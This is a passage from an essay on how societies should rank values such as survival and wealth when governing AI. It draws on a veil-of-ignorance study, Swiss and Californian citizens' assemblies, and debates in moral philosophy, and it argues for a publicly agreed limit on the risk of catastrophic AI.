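People also tend to favour rankings that benefit them. Rawls's remedy was the *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor in it.

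*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that tried this with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, in which some members had much better fields than others. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant chose between two principles for the group's AI assistant, which could help whoever was worst off or help those with the best fields so that the group collected as many trees as possible. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others chose behind the veil, without knowing.

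In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were about nine times as high behind the veil of ignorance as without it. In the next three, they were between two and five times as high. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The word "disadvantaged" may therefore explain part of the effect in the earlier studies.

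Weidinger and colleagues then gave people new fields and asked them to choose again, focusing on those who would now lose by keeping their principle. In the second study, 66% of people who had chosen to help the worst off from behind the veil did so again, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their position. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest switched once it stopped benefiting them, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil. The researchers relate this to reflective equilibrium, but their test is much simpler because nobody had to compare their principle with other cases.

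When participants explained their choices, those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often. In the first study, such remarks accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Even participants who knew that the rest of their group were computer programs, which have no use for trees, were more likely to help the worst off when choosing behind the veil.

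The veil of ignorance can also help decide whether survival should come before wealth, though that question is very different from how to divide a harvest. Someone who might turn out to be either a billionaire or a labourer with a curable disease would surely rank the labourer's medicine above the billionaire's status. They would also protect liberty, in case they turned out to be a dissident. It is less helpful in deciding when to launch a superintelligence, because the answer depends on whether the veil hides which generation people belong to. People who know they are alive today have more reason to hurry than people who might belong to any generation.

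### What citizens' assemblies put first

Citizens' assemblies give members of the public time to learn and argue before they decide. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in Lausanne for four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 answered a survey. They drew 40 members from the 177 who were willing to attend, using a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics.

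The 40 members' "cardinal principle" was that AI should serve human beings. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. None of the proposals mentions extinction, although the members wanted to limit how far AI can make decisions by itself. In the survey, 63% were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. But when respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 36% of the choices went to privacy and 21% to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

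An online programme open to all California residents produced a similar list, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The most popular themes were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for the safe use of AI.

Neither exercise supports putting survival above everything else. But the Californians volunteered to take part, and experts briefed the Swiss members on matters such as how AI works, data security and digital sovereignty. An assembly that spent a day on the odds of catastrophe might produce a different list. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues that a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, could go further and decide how fast the technology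 develops.

### Whether people discover values or make them

How much such a vote settles depends on what values are. *Moral realists* think some rankings are correct whatever anyone believes, so an assembly can only try to find the right one. *Constructivists* think people make values by working out together how to live. On their view, the arrival of AI could be what the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman calls a *constitutional moment*, a period in which citizens rewrite the basic rules of their society. If so, the right ranking won't exist until people create it.

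Realists reply that slavery was wrong even when nearly everyone accepted it. Constructivists can answer that the slaves had no say, so there was never a real agreement. This is a good answer, but it creates a problem for a ranking that concerns survival, since future people can't take part in any agreement made now. Somebody has to represent their interests, and constructivists need a reason to take those interests into account.

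A realist might want to ask a superintelligence which ranking is correct and then adopt it. A constructivist would object that this skips the debate that makes values people's own. Realists should be cautious too, because people can't check a moral answer the way they can check a mathematical proof, line by line. Both sides therefore have reason to want a public debate before a government acts on any ranking.

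### Testing "existence is the highest virtue"

Bryan Johnson's claim that existence is the highest virtue is bold enough to make a good test case. A virtue is normally a trait of character, such as courage, so he presumably means that existence is the highest *value*. He is giving advice as well as making a prediction, so a survey of future opinion couldn't confirm the claim. His best argument, about keeping options open, supports only a modified version of the claim.

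People who care about their own survival can prefer a different launch date from people who care about humanity's survival, but an AI that killed everyone would be a disaster for both groups. If the claim covers only catastrophes like that, both can accept it. A claim that narrow doesn't cover bedtimes or most of the rest of Johnson's programme.

The claim that safety comes before wealth works best as a threshold, a limit on the risk of any system the government releases. Lexical priority for safety would stop the government from ever releasing a system, while a relative weight would let a large enough gain in wealth justify almost any danger.

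Hard cases narrow the claim further. A strict survival rule would let a government stop a nurse from volunteering to treat Ebola patients. Most people admire such a nurse and would sooner give up the rule, so it should cover only risks that people impose on others. But every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians, so the rule can't forbid every such risk. If so few people wanted children that humanity was slowly dying out, a government could prevent extinction by forcing women to give birth. Anyone who finds that monstrous should conclude that the duty is to avoid killing people, not to keep the species going by any means.

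The claim now rests on three factual premises: an AI system could kill everyone, safety work can make this less likely, and someone can measure the risk well enough to apply a limit. The third is the weakest because experts currently disagree so widely that a system could pass or fail depending on whom the government asks. Independent assessors, not the developer, should therefore make the estimate and publish how uncertain it is.

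People with different values could accept a limit like this. Leo XIV could support it because it stops companies from risking people's lives without their consent, and a successionist could support it until researchers know which machines are conscious. Thiel might agree if enforcing it didn't require watching everyone. Andreessen would object that patients die during delays. He is right that those deaths count, which is a reason not to set the limit as low as possible.

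The limit also passes Rawls's test of public reason, and the public would probably accept it. In a 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans thought the world should spend a median of 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, and guessed that it spent a median of 2%. They would presumably welcome more protection, though the later survey suggests that most people wouldn't put it above health care. A citizens' assembly could propose the limit after hearing from both safety researchers and patients.

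A limit is also easy to raise if the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. The law should therefore require regular reviews and keep the limit in force until the public agrees to change it.

The strongest remaining version is that, as long as AI could kill everyone, nobody should release a system whose risk of doing so exceeds a low, publicly agreed limit. Within that limit, people may rank their values as they like. This rule is sensible, but it no longer makes existence the highest value, and it gives nobody a reason to care less about status.
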